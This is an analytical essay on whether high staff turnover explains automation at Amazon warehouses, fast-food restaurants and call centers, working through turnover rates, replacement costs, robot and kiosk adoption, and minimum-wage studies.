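Amazon had 15,000 robots in 2014, and Fortune (2019) reported that the fleet had doubled in the past year. The millionth robot arrived at a Japanese warehouse in June 2025, according to BTW Media. The fleet therefore grew by an average of a little under 50% a year from 2014 to 2025, so the doubling reported in 2019 was unusually fast, and it happened before the pandemic made hiring harder.

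Most of these machines still only move things. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports figures that Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon's robotics business, disclosed in October 2026. Amazon had more than a million robots, but only several thousand, less than 1% of the fleet, were arms that could pick up products or packages. Amazon expects the number of arms to more than double during 2026.

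### Turnover that Amazon accepted

The New York Times reported in 2021 that even before the pandemic, Amazon was losing about 3% of its hourly workers every week, or roughly 150% a year.

Other figures are lower. Amazon hired more than 770,000 hourly workers in 2019, while its total staff grew by 150,000 from about 650,000, so at least 620,000 people must have left, or about 86% of the average headcount. This rate includes office staff, who probably leave less often. Del Rey reported internal figures of 123% for 2019 and 159% for 2020 in *Leaked Amazon memo warns the company is running out of people*. Turnover across US transportation and warehousing was 46% and 59% in those years, and Amazon's workers helped raise that average.

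Amazon's policies kept turnover high. David Niekerk, who built the human resources operation for its warehouses, recalled that founder Jeff Bezos considered an entrenched workforce "a march to mediocrity". Workers' guaranteed raises stopped after three years on the job, and every year Amazon offered workers thousands of dollars to resign. Around 2014, the head of operations rejected Niekerk's proposal to create more leadership jobs for hourly workers.

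Amazon pays people to leave, so it probably didn't buy robots mainly to avoid replacing workers. It might still have wanted fewer people to quit in their first weeks, before their work had covered the cost of training them. But the evidence on its early robots suggests it bought them to reduce walking time and raise productivity.

### How turnover can use up the supply of workers

A very large employer with high turnover can run out of people to hire. Suppose 15,000 people in an area would work at a warehouse with 1,000 jobs, but each only once. At 150% annual turnover, the warehouse needs 1,500 new people a year and will run out in ten years. At 50%, it will run out in 30. A restaurant with 20 jobs and 150% turnover could keep hiring for 500 years. Newcomers and returning workers would lengthen all of these periods, but the warehouse would still be much more likely than the restaurant to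 run short of workers.

In a mid-2021 memo described by Del Rey, Amazon's researchers predicted that the company would exhaust its available US labor supply by 2024 if it didn't change. They expected this to happen by the end of 2021 in Phoenix, where turnover had risen from 128% to 205% in a year. They counted only people with suitable incomes who lived near Amazon's facilities as available. Karen Weise, one of the Times reporters, told Marketplace (2021) that about 5% of the American workforce had to apply to Amazon each year to meet its needs.

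The researchers considered six ways to delay the shortage. Their estimates show that automation was not the most powerful one:

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Raise minimum pay by $1.50 an hour | Three more years of hiring |
| Bring turnover back to its 2019 level | Three more years of hiring |
| Give existing workers 10% more hours | 118,000 fewer new hires |
| Raise productivity 25% through automation by the end of 2024 | A slight delay |

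A modest raise would have delayed a labor shortage at Amazon for longer than meeting its existing automation target. The company did raise average starting pay above $18 an hour in late 2021, and it stopped testing many applicants for marijuana.

The predicted national shortage didn't stop Amazon from growing. By spring 2022 it had too many workers in some areas, and *Amazon’s warehouse problems?* (Mellor, 2022) reported that it also had too much warehouse space. Its US workforce reached almost 1.2 million by October 2025. The forecast may have been wrong, or the changes in pay and hiring may have helped prevent a shortage. Slower growth in online shopping after the pandemic probably helped too.

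### Did the robots come before the hiring trouble?

Amazon bought Kiva nine years before its researchers wrote the memo, and it doubled its robot fleet in 2019, also before the memo. Hiring trouble therefore can't explain why Amazon began using robots, although it could have affected how quickly the company bought more after 2021.

It is less clear whether high turnover came before the robots, because the internal figures begin in 2019. Turnover may already have been high in 2012, but robots didn't keep it low afterward. The Staten Island warehouse that the Times investigated had robotic shelves, and managers there used software to monitor how fast people worked and how long they paused.

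Robots may even have given workers new reasons to leave. 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) summarizes a study that found 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries of the kind linked to repetitive movement. On Reddit, workers described the robotic sites as easier on the body but more mentally draining.

### The plans that became public in 2025

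In October 2025 the Times reported on internal documents about Amazon's next round of automation (text in apicciano's post, *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*). Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item the company picked, packed and delivered. Executives hoped to avoid adding more than 600,000 workers by 2033 while selling twice as many products. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

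The model for these plans was a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, that opened in 2024 with a thousand robots. Amazon employed a quarter fewer people there than it would have without automation, and expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. It planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. At an existing warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, it expected to handle 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer workers than the 4,000 it then employed. With the full reduction, each remaining worker would handle about 57% more items (1.1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.57). Amazon planned to make these cuts without layoffs.

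The Times linked the greater urgency of these plans to Amazon's huge hiring spree during the pandemic. But the documents also contain a financial case. The robotics team had cut the plan's cost to less than $10 billion and expected it to save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. Board members had pressed executives to do more with less, and the chief executive, Andy Jassy, was cutting costs across the business. At Stone Mountain, a job seeker told the Times that he hadn't seen a listing at the warehouse for five months. One person's search can't establish what the local labor market was like, but Amazon was evidently willing to automate a site where it wasn't desperate for applicants.

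Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the views of one group inside the company. It pointed out that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holidays. Udit Madan, head of worldwide operations, said Amazon had often used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere. *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) describes an earlier interview in which Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, went further. Asked whether a warehouse with 1,000 workers would need fewer as robots improved, he said it could have 1,000 or more. Average staffing per site was at a 16-year low, though partly because Amazon had opened many small delivery depots.

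Bishop (2026), in *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations*, reported on Project Tetromino, an internal effort to automate delivery stations, the last buildings packages pass through before delivery. The project could use technology from the startup Boxbot, which stores packages in trays and puts them in order for loading. This is a plausible response to hiring trouble, because delivery stations have to be close to customers, while Amazon can put some other warehouses where workers are easier to find. But the technology could also save time even if hiring were easy.

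### How much does turnover add to Amazon's case for robots?

Amazon's turnover is high enough to noticeably affect the result of the cost rule for replacing workers with machines. Engadget's *Amazon’s attrition costs $8 billion annually according to leaked documents* describes internal papers from 2022 covering staff at all levels of Amazon's worldwide consumer operations. One estimate was that reducing turnover by 15% would save $726 million a year.

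If this covers a million workers with 150% turnover, there are 1.5 million departures a year, and a 15% reduction prevents 225,000 of them. Each prevented departure then saves about $3,200, so turnover costs about $4,800 per post each year. Amazon's warehouse staff worked about 27 hours a week in 2020, which at $18 an hour is about $25,000 a year. Turnover therefore adds almost a fifth to the wage cost of each post.

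If Amazon's turnover matched the 2020 sector average of 59%, it would cost about $1,900 per job. Amazon's turnover above that average strengthens the case for a machine about as much as a 12% pay raise would. This estimate is rough because managers cost more to replace than packers, and Amazon told Engadget that it sometimes rejects or corrects figures in internal documents. Using the full $8 billion would give a higher cost of about $5,300 per departure.

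High turnover could well lead an employer to choose a machine that costs slightly more than a worker's wage, but it makes little difference if the machine can't do the task.

### Which warehouse tasks came first?

Picking (taking products off the shelves) and stowing (putting new stock on them) were among the last tasks at Amazon to get robots, and people still do most of them. These are two of the most common warehouse jobs, so they probably account for much of Amazon's hiring. If turnover had determined the order of automation, Amazon should have started with them.

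The leaked turnover figures don't separate pickers from other workers, but the physical strain of each task gives some idea of why people might quit:

| Task | Strain on workers | Amazon's robot | What the machine has to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shelves | Miles of walking | Kiva, bought in 2012 | Standard shelves on a flat floor |
| Sorting packages | Repeated lifting | Robin, tested from 2021 | Boxes and envelopes in a pile |
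| Loading carts | Lifting up to 50 pounds | Cardinal, in use by 2024 | Packages of different sizes |
| Consolidating stock | Repeated reaching | Sparrow, introduced in 2022 | Loose products of many shapes |
| Picking and stowing | Ladders, bending and a fast pace | Vulcan, deployed from late 2024 | Loose products in crowded compartments |

A Kiva robot lifts a whole shelf, which has the same shape whatever is on it, so it doesn't have to recognize or grip individual items. Amazon could therefore automate the carrying and leave the harder job of picking out items to people. Its later Hercules robot was also shorter, at about 20 centimeters instead of 30. This left more room for stock, which would have been useful even without labor turnover.

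Amazon's Robin robot sorts finished packages, which have flat surfaces that its suction cups can grip. The hard part is choosing which one to pick up from an overlapping pile. A large package offers more surface to grip, but a smaller one may be lying on top of it. Engineers first wrote rules for choosing by size or height, then trained a model on records of earlier attempts to predict which grip would work. In a test with about 1.16 million attempts per method, success rose from 92.28% with the best set of rules to 93.73% with the model, a small gain that meant over 16,000 fewer failures.

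Unpackaged products are harder for robots to grip because a book, a shirt and a bottle each need a different grasp. Sparrow, a robotic arm, handles them in open containers. After a worker removes the items for an order, Sparrow combines the remaining items so that fuller containers go back into storage. Dresser said in October 2026 that Sparrow now uses foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, to deal with the variety of products.

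Amazon's Vulcan robot has to reach into small compartments, some with fabric sides, where products block each other and elastic bands keep them from falling out. Force sensors measure how hard it is pushing. Amazon uses it for the highest and lowest shelves, where a person would need a ladder or have to bend down. Physical strain on workers therefore influenced which part of the job Amazon automated first, although picking as a whole had to wait for better technology.

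虎嗅网 reports results from Vulcan's early use in picking, between January and March 2025. After Amazon filtered out unsuitable requests, the robot received 6,561. It tried to remove the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of its attempts but only 71.5% of the requests it received. Most failures happened before an attempt, because the robot couldn't move the elastic band or find a safe way to grip the item.

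When Vulcan fails to pick an item, a mobile robot has to carry the whole shelf to a human picker. At the early success rate, if each shelf had one item to pick, about 28 of every 100 shelves would need this extra trip, which can cause congestion. Vulcan has probably improved since then, and Amazon expects to use it more widely in 2027. But a worker who will quit next month can still be a better picker today than a robot that can't complete more than a quarter of its picks.

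Trailer unloading is another strenuous job that robots did not take over early. Workers lift boxes in a narrow space that can be very hot or cold, and a wrong move can bring down a stack. The boxes' flat sides help a robot, but it also has to drive into the trailer and adapt to the way the boxes were loaded. The logistics company DHL began using Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, in 2023, more than a decade after Amazon bought Kiva. In 2025, DHL agreed to take another 1,000 robots.

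Counting announcements as adoption can also overstate progress. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms, in October 2025. It had stopped using the system by February 2026, according to an update to its own article, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), though it kept the underlying technology.

### Humanoids in warehouses

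Humanoid robots have mostly taken on a narrow carrying task. GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, began paying to use a two-legged robot called Digit at a site near Atlanta in June 2024. Digit takes plastic containers from mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. Its maker, Agility Robotics, announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers there. That averages about 200 a day over 17 months, and a person could move 200 in a few hours.

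Robot.com's humanoid fleet is also tiny, and even several hundred such robots would be few compared with Amazon's million machines. Humanoids can work in buildings designed for people, without new shelves or conveyors, so they could eventually be useful to warehouses that can't justify a complete redesign. For now, though, their main warehouse job is to handle the steps between other machines.

### Why most warehouses didn't follow Amazon

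Amazon has far more turnover, robots and orders than the average warehouse. Its robots seem to fit the claim about turnover, but the number of orders could also explain them. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who studies automation, told the Times that no other company had the same incentive to automate.

The 30 cents per item that Amazon hoped to save is worth far more in a large warehouse than in a small one. The Staten Island warehouse brought in 1.68 million items in one week in May 2020. At that volume, the savings would be about $500,000 a week, or $26 million a year. A warehouse that handles 10,000 items a week would save only $156,000 a year, about the pay of three of Amazon's robot technicians. Even that figure is generous, because Amazon's estimate includes delivery and depends on a network that a small company doesn't have. The small warehouse might lose workers at the same rate, but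 it would have much more trouble paying for the robots.

DHL estimated in 2016 that about 80% of warehouses were run by hand with no supporting automation. The share has presumably fallen since, because companies have begun renting robots by the month or by the item. Turnover in US transportation and warehousing was already 46% in 2019, but that alone wasn't enough to bring robots into most warehouses.

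Walmart operates at a scale similar to Amazon's but takes a different approach to keeping workers. More than 75% of managers in its US stores began as hourly employees, and some former Amazon workers rated Walmart as the better employer. Walmart has still invested heavily in automated warehouses. In 2023 it told investors it expected automation to serve about 65% of its stores by early 2026. The company found automation worthwhile without Amazon's personnel policies, but its warehouses may also have high turnover, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turnover.

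Demand for fast delivery is another reason. Retailers told Fortune in 2019 that they couldn't meet demand for next-day delivery without warehouse automation. Fast delivery leaves less time to make up for slow picking or for a shortage of trained workers caused by turnover, so warehouses with these problems miss more deadlines. During the pandemic, trucks sat outside Amazon warehouses that lacked the workers to unload them, and some customers waited a month for their orders.

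Turnover is therefore most likely to affect the timing of automation at a large, busy warehouse where a machine can already do the task and is close to paying for itself. If two such warehouses handle similar goods and make similar delivery promises, the one that loses more workers would probably buy the machine sooner. But order volume predicts where a machine is close to paying for itself better than turnover does, and the history of Amazon's robots suggests that the difficulty of gripping the goods is a better predictor of which task will be automated next.

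## Why does fast food, with so much turnover, still cook by hand?

A typical fast-food restaurant replaces more than its entire hourly staff every year, yet people still do nearly all the cooking. Kitchen robots are expensive for the amount of labor they save, and turnover adds only about $2 an hour to the cost of a worker. Restaurants have automated ordering much more than cooking because a touch screen or a voice program can take an order without handling any food.

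### How high is turnover in fast food?

Turnover figures for fast food usually come from Black Box Intelligence, a company that collects staffing data from restaurant chains. Its figures cover limited-service restaurants, where customers generally pay before they eat. Hourly staff turnover there peaked at 173% in early 2022 and was 135% in the third quarter of 2024, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *New Research Report Tracks Labor Trends*. Duck Hub, a site that compiles restaurant statistics, gives Black Box's 2025 figure as about 110%, down from 133% in 2019. The 2024 report draws on 158 brands that all run several restaurants, so it leaves out independent owners.

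Government payroll records suggest a similar level of turnover. Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of a recent study, gives a normal separation rate of 25% to 30% a quarter, or 100% to 120% a year, though these figures may include table-service restaurants.

The JOLTS rate for accommodation and food services is much lower, at about 66% for 2025. Table-service restaurants can't explain most of the gap, since Black Box puts their hourly turnover at about 92%. Hotels, salaried managers and independent restaurants may explain more of it. About three-quarters of departures from the sector are quits, according to Georgia CEO's *Hospitality Workers Quit at a Higher Rate Than Any Other Industry* (2026).

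Restaurants refill these jobs fairly quickly. *Why Great Hiring Is the Restaurant Industry's Best Investment* (2026), from Workday, which sells hiring software, puts the average time to fill an hourly job at 16 days. At 110% turnover, each job is then empty for about 18 days a year. Black Box estimates that replacing an hourly worker costs $2,706, so turnover costs nearly $3,000 per job each year. For a 30-hour-a-week job, that is $1.91 an hour, or 13% of a $15 wage. The true cost could be higher, because new hourly employees take an average of 31.8 days to start earning the restaurant more than they cost, according to the National Restaurant Association (2026).

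Turnover in fast food is high, but owners can now usually find replacements. In surveys by the same association, cited by Duck Hub, 78% of restaurant operators were short of staff in 2021, compared with only 22% in 2025.

### Kiosks and apps

McDonald's has the best-documented kiosks. Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2021), in *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, phoned about 10,000 of its US restaurants every year and, from 2017, asked whether they had touch-screen ordering. The share with kiosks rose from 20% in 2017 to 73% in 2020. The chain has about 14,000 US restaurants, so roughly 10,000 had kiosks in 2020, and the number is probably higher now.

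Other chains are still adding self-order kiosks. Pilot, which runs travel centers, has put 156 of them in 78 Wendy's restaurants (QSR Web, 2026, *Pilot deploys 156 self-order kiosks at Wendy’s locations*). A national total is hard to work out because companies don't always report kiosks separately. Shake Shack, for example, now counts kiosk, app and web orders together as digital sales (Cansler, 2026, *Shake Shack redraws digital line around kiosks*).

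Kiosks don't seem to have saved much labor. A McDonald's executive said they either had no effect on staffing or increased it, according to Reason (2018). The company also said that customers tended to place larger orders on a screen, and that it was moving some staff to table service and to helping customers. McDonald's had a reason to play down job losses, but Yoon (2023), who had no such reason, found much the same in *Technology adoption and jobs*. In a survey of South Korean restaurants from 2018 to 2021, those that installed kiosks kept about as many full-time and part-time employees, though they used fewer unpaid family members and paid part-time workers less.

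Yoon compared similar restaurants and accounted for local Covid cases, but restaurants that expect more customers may be more likely to buy kiosks, which would hide some of the labor the kiosks save. The effect may also be small because taking orders is only part of a cashier's job. Cashiers also fill drinks and pack bags between customers, and a restaurant with more orders needs more of both.

In the US, quick-service and fast-casual restaurants employed 67,000 (2%) more people in October 2026 than before the pandemic, according to the National Restaurant Association. Kiosks haven't caused a visible fall in total employment, though the restaurants might have hired even more without them.

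Kiosks also break down or confuse people. QSR Web's *Canopy survey finds kiosk reliability remains a challenge for QSRs* (2026) reports that they still frustrate many customers. Canopy is a technology vendor, so it may benefit from drawing attention to the problem. But a faulty kiosk does limited damage, because the customer can order at the counter instead.

### AI at the drive-through

A drive-through order is harder for a computer to take than a kiosk order because the customer speaks, often over engine noise, and may change the order halfway through. McDonald's tested an IBM system at more than 100 restaurants and ended the partnership in mid-2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to Restaurant Business, voice AI is especially difficult for the largest chains because dialects and ordering habits vary across the US. McDonald's said it still believed in the technology, and by July 2026 it was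 experimenting with AI ordering again (Hong, 2026, *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*).

Taco Bell had its own doubts about AI ordering in 2025, after its AI had taken more than two million orders. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) concluded that drive-through ordering looked for the moment like "a task only people can handle." But by the end of June 2026, Taco Bell had voice AI in more than 890 US restaurants and planned to add more, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. People still take the orders at most of the chain's US restaurants, which number well over 7,000.

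Hi Auto, a supplier whose customers include the chicken chain Bojangles, has its system in about 1,000 restaurants in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Taco Bell, which uses a different supplier, brings the total to about 1,900. Wendy's and several smaller chains would add more.

The best accuracy figures come from mystery shoppers whom the research company Intouch Insight sent to three chains in 2025. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* reports how often an employee had to step in:

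| Chain | Orders where an employee stepped in | Shoppers who found ordering "easy and smooth" |
|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 23% |

The article's tone favors Hi Auto, and the test was small. Shoppers confirmed that AI was taking the order on 120 visits. The percentages fit about 40 visits per chain, so the 3% at Bojangles was probably a single order. But the gap between one intervention in 40 visits and 12 or 13 is too large to be luck. Some of it may come from differences in menus and customers, and Taco Bell has had a year to improve since then.

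The intervention rate, the share of orders that staff have to take over, largely determines how much labor the system saves. Suppose a drive-through handles 60 orders an hour at 45 seconds each, which would take an employee 45 minutes. If the intervention rate is 30% and staff spend 45 seconds on each of those orders, they still spend 13.5 minutes an hour on ordering. At 3%, they spend less than a minute and a half.

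But these interruptions come at unpredictable moments, so someone still has to wear a headset and stay close enough to answer. That person can do more work between interruptions, but the restaurant can't easily take them off the schedule. Taco Bell's parent company, Yum Brands, told Fortune that voice AI would free workers for other tasks, such as preparing food. If so, restaurants would be automating ordering to get more people into the kitchen.

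### Kitchen robots

Robots that cook or assemble food appear to be in far fewer restaurants than kiosks or voice AI, and several well-known projects have stayed small. Flippy, a robotic arm made by Miso Robotics, lowers baskets of food into hot oil and lifts them out. The hamburger chain White Castle began testing it in 2020 and announced in 2022 that it planned to put it in 100 restaurants. The same year, Chipotle tested Chippy, a Miso robot that fried tortilla chips, but didn't roll it out across the chain. In 2024 Chipotle began testing two other machines in one restaurant each. One cut, cored and peeled avocados, and the other assembled bowls for online orders.

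The salad chain Sweetgreen went further with its Infinite Kitchen, which drops measured ingredients into bowls as they move along a conveyor. Sweetgreen opened the first restaurant with the system in 2023 and had a few dozen at most by the end of 2025. Even this machine doesn't cook, and people still chop and roast the ingredients, load them into it and finish the bowls.

Sweetgreen's executives told investors that each system cost around $500,000 and saved labor worth about 7% of sales. At a restaurant with annual sales of $2.8 million, that saves about $196,000 a year, enough to cover the system's cost in about two and a half years. At a restaurant with annual sales of $1 million, covering the cost takes more than seven years. In late 2025, Sweetgreen agreed to sell the business that makes the system to Wonder, a food delivery company, while continuing to use it.

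A fry robot illustrates how little turnover changes the decision. Suppose it rents for $3,000 a month, about what Miso charged for Flippy in 2022. That is $36,000 a year, so if workers earn $15 an hour and turnover costs nothing, the robot has to save 6.6 hours of labor a day to break even. Adding Black Box's replacement cost, spread over a 30-hour week, gives:

| Wage | Annual turnover | Labor cost per hour, with replacement | Hours a day the robot must save |
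|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 55% | $15.95 | 6.2 |
| $15 | 110% | $16.91 | 5.8 |
| $15 | 220% | $18.82 | 5.2 |
| $20 | 110% | $21.91 | 4.5 |

Doubling turnover from 110% to 220% strengthens the financial case for a robot less than raising the hourly wage from $15 to $20 does. Turnover of 220% would be extreme even for fast food, while $20 is already the legal minimum at large chains in California.

Whether the robot can save that many hours depends on the schedule. Suppose a restaurant is open 16 hours a day. During the four busiest hours, ten people work and one of them does nothing but fry, so the robot can replace that person. During the other 12 hours, three people share all the work, and each spends a few minutes an hour at the fryer. The robot frees those minutes, but the restaurant still needs three people to cook, serve and clean. It therefore saves about four hours of pay a day, which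 isn't enough to cover the rent at any of the wages in the table. A very busy restaurant, or one that fries nearly everything it sells, would get closer.

### Why ordering came before cooking

An order is information, so software can send it to the kitchen without handling or heating food. The same program works in thousands of restaurants with different floor plans. Customers also take over part of the work by entering their orders at a kiosk or in an app on their own device, and they can correct mistakes before they pay.

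Cooking involves many short physical tasks. Someone who makes burgers also opens boxes, restocks sauces, wipes surfaces and checks whether the lettuce has gone brown. Much of the repetitive work that suits a machine has already moved to factories, which deliver frozen patties and precut fries. The tasks left in the restaurant are varied, and few take up a whole shift.

Space is another obstacle. A robot needs room for its arm and for people to work safely around it, and kitchens are often cramped already. Chains are also moving to smaller restaurants with simpler layouts, according to Coleman Report's *Quick Service Restaurants Shifting Costs from Labor to Physical Layout*. A new restaurant could be designed to include a robot, but a smaller building has less room to add one later.

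A machine that touches food also has to be cleaned every day, and one that works over a fryer collects grease. The time staff spend cleaning it has to be subtracted from the labor it saves. Breakdowns are more disruptive in the kitchen than at the counter. If a fry robot stops at noon, the restaurant has to find someone to fry or stop selling fries. An owner who keeps an extra person on the shift in case it breaks down loses most of the benefit.

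Franchising also gives a chain more reason to promote kiosks than robots. About 90% of McDonald's restaurants in Ashenfelter and Jurajda's data belonged to franchisees, independent owners who run them under the company's name. A franchisee typically buys the equipment and pays the company a percentage of sales. The company therefore gains directly from a kiosk that leads customers to order more, but not from a robot that only cuts the franchisee's wage bill. Kiosks spread at a similar pace in franchised and company-owned McDonald's, so franchising didn't hold them back.

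Turnover does little to explain why automation reached fast-food cashiers before cooks. It would have to be much higher among cashiers than among cooks, but in many restaurants the same people do both jobs.

### When wages rise and turnover falls

Minimum wage increases are a useful test because they both raise pay and reduce turnover. Machines should spread faster after an increase if high wages drive automation, but more slowly if turnover does.

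Higher minimum wages are well known to reduce turnover. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum wage effects and monopsony explanations*, compared large counties in California and New York, where minimum wages rose steeply from 2014, with similar counties in states that kept the federal minimum. By the end of 2019, the increases had lowered the separation rate by 4.3% among restaurant workers and by 19.7% among the newest hires.

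Ashenfelter and Jurajda found that McDonald's restaurants did not install touch screens sooner when their local minimum wage went up. In the yearly data for 2017 to 2020, a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with about a 1.7 percentage point lower chance of installing screens in a given year. This would fit the turnover explanation, because restaurants that kept their workers longer would have had less reason to automate quickly, but the estimate is imprecise and disappears over a longer period. Between 2010 and 2020, a 10% larger increase in the minimum wage changed the share of restaurants with screens by almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way.

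Higher wages and lower turnover may have cancelled each other out, but this is unlikely because a raise usually costs far more than the resignations it prevents. More likely, McDonald's introduced the screens nationwide for reasons that had little to do with local labor costs, such as larger orders. The result may not apply to a small franchise chain that chooses its own equipment. Wiltshire and colleagues also thought higher wages were unlikely to lead to automation in fast food, but they relied on Ashenfelter and Jurajda's work, so their view isn't independent evidence.

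Studies of the whole economy do find that higher minimum wages reduce employment in jobs that machines can do. Grace Lordan and David Neumark estimated in *People Versus Machines* (2018), using US survey data from 1980 to 2015, that a $1 increase in the minimum wage lowered the share of low-skilled workers in automatable jobs by 0.43 percentage points. They inferred automation from which jobs shrank and didn't observe any machines. Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan, whose 2019 study Ashenfelter and Jurajda describe, found that the effect was limited to routine mental work, such as a cashier's, and may not extend to routine manual work. That matches restaurants, where machines took over some of the ordering but little of the cooking.

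California provides a more recent test. In April 2024 the state raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimates that average fast-food pay rose by about 7%. Pay rose less than the minimum wage partly because the data include small chains that the law doesn't cover. The quarterly separation rate fell by 3 to 6 percentage points, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper.

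For a worker who earned $18 an hour, a 7% raise costs the employer $1.26 an hour. If turnover falls by a fifth, the employer saves about 38 cents an hour on replacements. Labor still costs about 88 cents an hour more, so the law should have made machines more attractive despite the lower turnover.

There are signs that California's $20 fast-food minimum wage sped up automation, but they come from interested parties. Kiosk companies told Food On Demand that demand was highest in California. According to an opinion column in CalMatters (2026), UC Santa Cruz researchers interviewed owners and managers representing more than 100 franchise restaurants in the state, and their report lists kiosks, mobile apps and AI drive-through ordering among the law's effects. Owners who opposed the law had a reason to emphasize its costs, and restaurants in other states were buying the same technology without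 a $20 minimum wage. The interviews also point to shorter hours. However, the Shift Project's *Early Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage* (2024), which surveyed 3,420 of the state's fast-food workers and compared them with similar workers elsewhere, found no effect on hours.

Employment data don't show whether kiosks replaced workers either. Dube's preferred method shows almost no job losses, while *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) finds that employment was about 3.5% lower after two years. Even if the larger figure is right, kiosks may not be the cause. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that restaurant prices in California's big metropolitan areas rose by 3.3% to 3.6% relative to other areas, and customers may have bought less as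 a result. Clemens and colleagues think that changes in how restaurants produce food probably contributed to the price increase, but those changes could be new machines, a shorter menu or something else.

A study that starts in April 2024 could also miss some of the automation. Pandit points out that restaurants had known about the raise since September 2023, and many had already begun to adjust. A survey of California restaurants' equipment before September 2023 and after April 2024, with a comparison group in other states, would be a much better test than counting jobs.

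### Do people stay longer in automated restaurants?

Sweetgreen told investors that turnover was lower in its first restaurants with the Infinite Kitchen. Sweetgreen owned the machine's maker at the time, so it made this claim as a seller as well as a user. The claim was also based on a couple of newly opened restaurants, which may have had better managers or more enthusiastic staff than average.

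The claim is plausible. A machine that fills bowls eases the lunchtime rush, and people may find the remaining work less tiring. But automation could also leave staff with the dirtiest tasks and the angriest customers. Yoon found that South Korean restaurants with kiosks paid their part-time workers less, which would, if anything, give those workers a reason to leave.

Industry averages weakly support the claim. Between 2019 and 2025, Black Box's measure of turnover among hourly workers fell by 17% in limited-service restaurants, where kiosks and voice AI are most common, and by 9% in table-service ones. Pay could explain this just as well. According to Black Box Intelligence's *May 2026 Monthly Second Helping* (2026), limited-service turnover was 19% lower in states that raised their minimum wage in 2025 than in states that didn't. Those states may differ in other ways, but the studies of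 minimum wages also find that restaurant workers stay longer when they are paid more. Owners who mainly want to reduce turnover therefore have better evidence for raising pay than for automating.

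## Are call centers adopting AI because their workers keep leaving?

Turnover gives call centers a good reason to buy AI that helps workers or recruits them, but it does less to explain why they buy AI that replaces workers. In rich countries, software that can resolve a customer's request costs so much less than a person that savings on hiring rarely change the decision.

### Which call centers lose the most workers?

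A company can run its call centers in-house or outsource them, at home or offshore. In *Ownership Status Matters*, Batt, Doellgast and Kwon (2006) surveyed 310 centers that served US customers. Turnover was lowest in US in-house centers, higher in Indian offshore centers, and highest in US outsourced centers.

Recent figures by type of center come mostly from companies that sell outsourcing. Open Access BPO (2019) published the US figures below, but its categories match those in *US Call Center Industry 2004*, a national survey of 470 centers, so the figures are probably more than 20 years old. The Philippine figures are from Piton-Global's *What is the attrition rate in Philippine call centers*.

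| Type of center | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|
| US, outsourced | 51% |
| US, in-house, retail | 47% |
| US, in-house, serving large businesses | 28% |
| US, in-house, telecommunications | 26% |
| Philippines, outsourced (2024) | 45–50% |
| Philippines, in-house (2024) | 30–35% |

Researchers often quote a higher US turnover figure of 60%. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) and *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) both take it from the same 2020 industry estimate, which the second paper gives as "up to 60%". One vendor, Stealth Agents, disputes the usual ranking, claiming that well-managed outsourced teams have 25% to 35% lower turnover than comparable in-house teams. But picking only the well-managed ones makes outsourcing look better than it is.

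Agents deal with frustrated callers, some of whom swear at them, and many agents in the Philippines work at night to match US business hours. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) describes low wages and demanding shifts in Davao City. In Batt and colleagues' data, quit rates were higher where agents followed scripts or earned more of their pay as commission, and lower where they had a union, better relative pay or more say over how to do the work.

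Scripts make a job both duller and easier for software to copy. Outsourced centers in the 2004 survey were the most scripted and the most closely monitored. If these centers did automate first, it would be hard to tell whether turnover or scripting was the reason.

Replacing a call center agent is expensive compared with replacing a cook or a cashier. McKinsey's *Boosting contact center performance through employee engagement* puts the cost at $10,000 to $20,000, including training and the new agent's slow first weeks. For a $40,000 job with 51% turnover, that is $5,100 to $10,200 a year, or 13% to 26% of the wage. With 26% turnover, it is about half as much. McKinsey sells advice to companies with this problem, so its estimate may be high, but turnover could plausibly affect a call center's decisions more than a restaurant's.

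### How AI handles a request

Suppose a customer phones about a blender that arrived broken.

1. Speech recognition turns the customer's words into text. A written chat skips this step.
2. A language model works out what the customer wants, such as a refund for a particular order.
3. The system checks who the customer is. Security checks cost US contact centers $12.7 billion a year, according to ContactBabel's *The 2024 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2024).
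4. The system looks up the order and the refund rules. If the rules allow a refund, it instructs the payment software to send one.
5. It tells the customer what it has done and asks whether that solves the problem. If the rules don't cover the case, or the customer asks for a person, it passes the conversation to an agent.

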